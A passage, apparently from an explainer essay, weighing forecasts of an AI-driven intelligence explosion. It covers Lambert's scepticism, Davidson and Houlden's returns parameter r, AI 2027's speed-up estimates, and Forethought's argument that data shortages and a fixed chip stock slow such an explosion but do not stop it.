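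The evidence from Anthropic only partly supports Lambert. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress took roughly a tenfold increase in the speed of researchers' work, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Most of the gain in labour was therefore lost, as Lambert would expect. But the doubling counts against his April 2025 prediction, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, that AI's progress "will not be an obvious acceleration".

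In Davidson and Houlden's terms, Lambert argues that *r* is below 1. If he is right, each doubling of software takes longer than the last, and there is no explosion for retraining to delay. A reader who replied to the April 2025 article pointed out that *AI 2027* allows for some of this friction. It forecasts that superhuman programmers would speed up research only fivefold, and that people without AI help would then need about five more years to build an AI that can do all of AI research.

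Lambert was less sceptical about training itself. He described post-training as messy work in which developers train and merge many checkpoints to add abilities one by one. But he was confident that developers would learn to keep training models in use, and thought this was probably already possible. He thought the harder problem was that developers would have no time for the usual safety training if a model's weights kept changing.

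### Running out of good data

Faster training runs help only if there is useful data to train on. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data bottlenecks will slow an intelligence explosion in two ways but won't stop it.

One obstacle is the loss of human examples to learn from. Developers now improve their data largely by filtering human text, paying experts to demonstrate their work and building RL tasks from existing software. None of these methods provides examples of AI research better than the best humans can do. The AI would have to produce those examples itself, for instance by thinking about a problem for much longer than usual and then training on the result. This takes compute, and extra chips cannot shorten the time spent thinking.

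The article calls the other a paradigm tax. Today's models can work with the transformer, the network design behind most of them, because they were trained on millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If an AI invents a better design, the next model will have only a few write-ups of it to learn from. That model might be worse at research with the new design than its predecessor was with the old one, until somebody generates enough examples.

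Forethought expects these problems to slow each step by a similar proportion. If every doubling took 50 per cent longer, the 5-month explosion would take 7.5 months and the 16-month one would take 24. *N* would stay the same, so progress would start more slowly but accelerate in the same way. Forethought would be surprised if data made an explosion take more than twice as long.

In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, thinks a data shortage will definitely slow an intelligence explosion, because an AI first needs data to master research on new models. Davidson told Transformer that "the market economy will find a way". The two positions are closer than they sound, since Forethought's article also says that data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. Forethought's confidence is mostly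 about progress after that automation.

Forethought's article treats a fixed stock of chips as a more serious limit. Some of the best algorithms may work only in larger training runs, and developers would stop finding those if the stock stopped growing. The article suggests that this might halve *r*, which would lower the median from 1.2 to 0.6 and make progress slow down instead of accelerating. However, Davidson and Houlden had already cut *r* from 3 to 1.7 for the same reason, so halving their final figure would count much of the effect twice.
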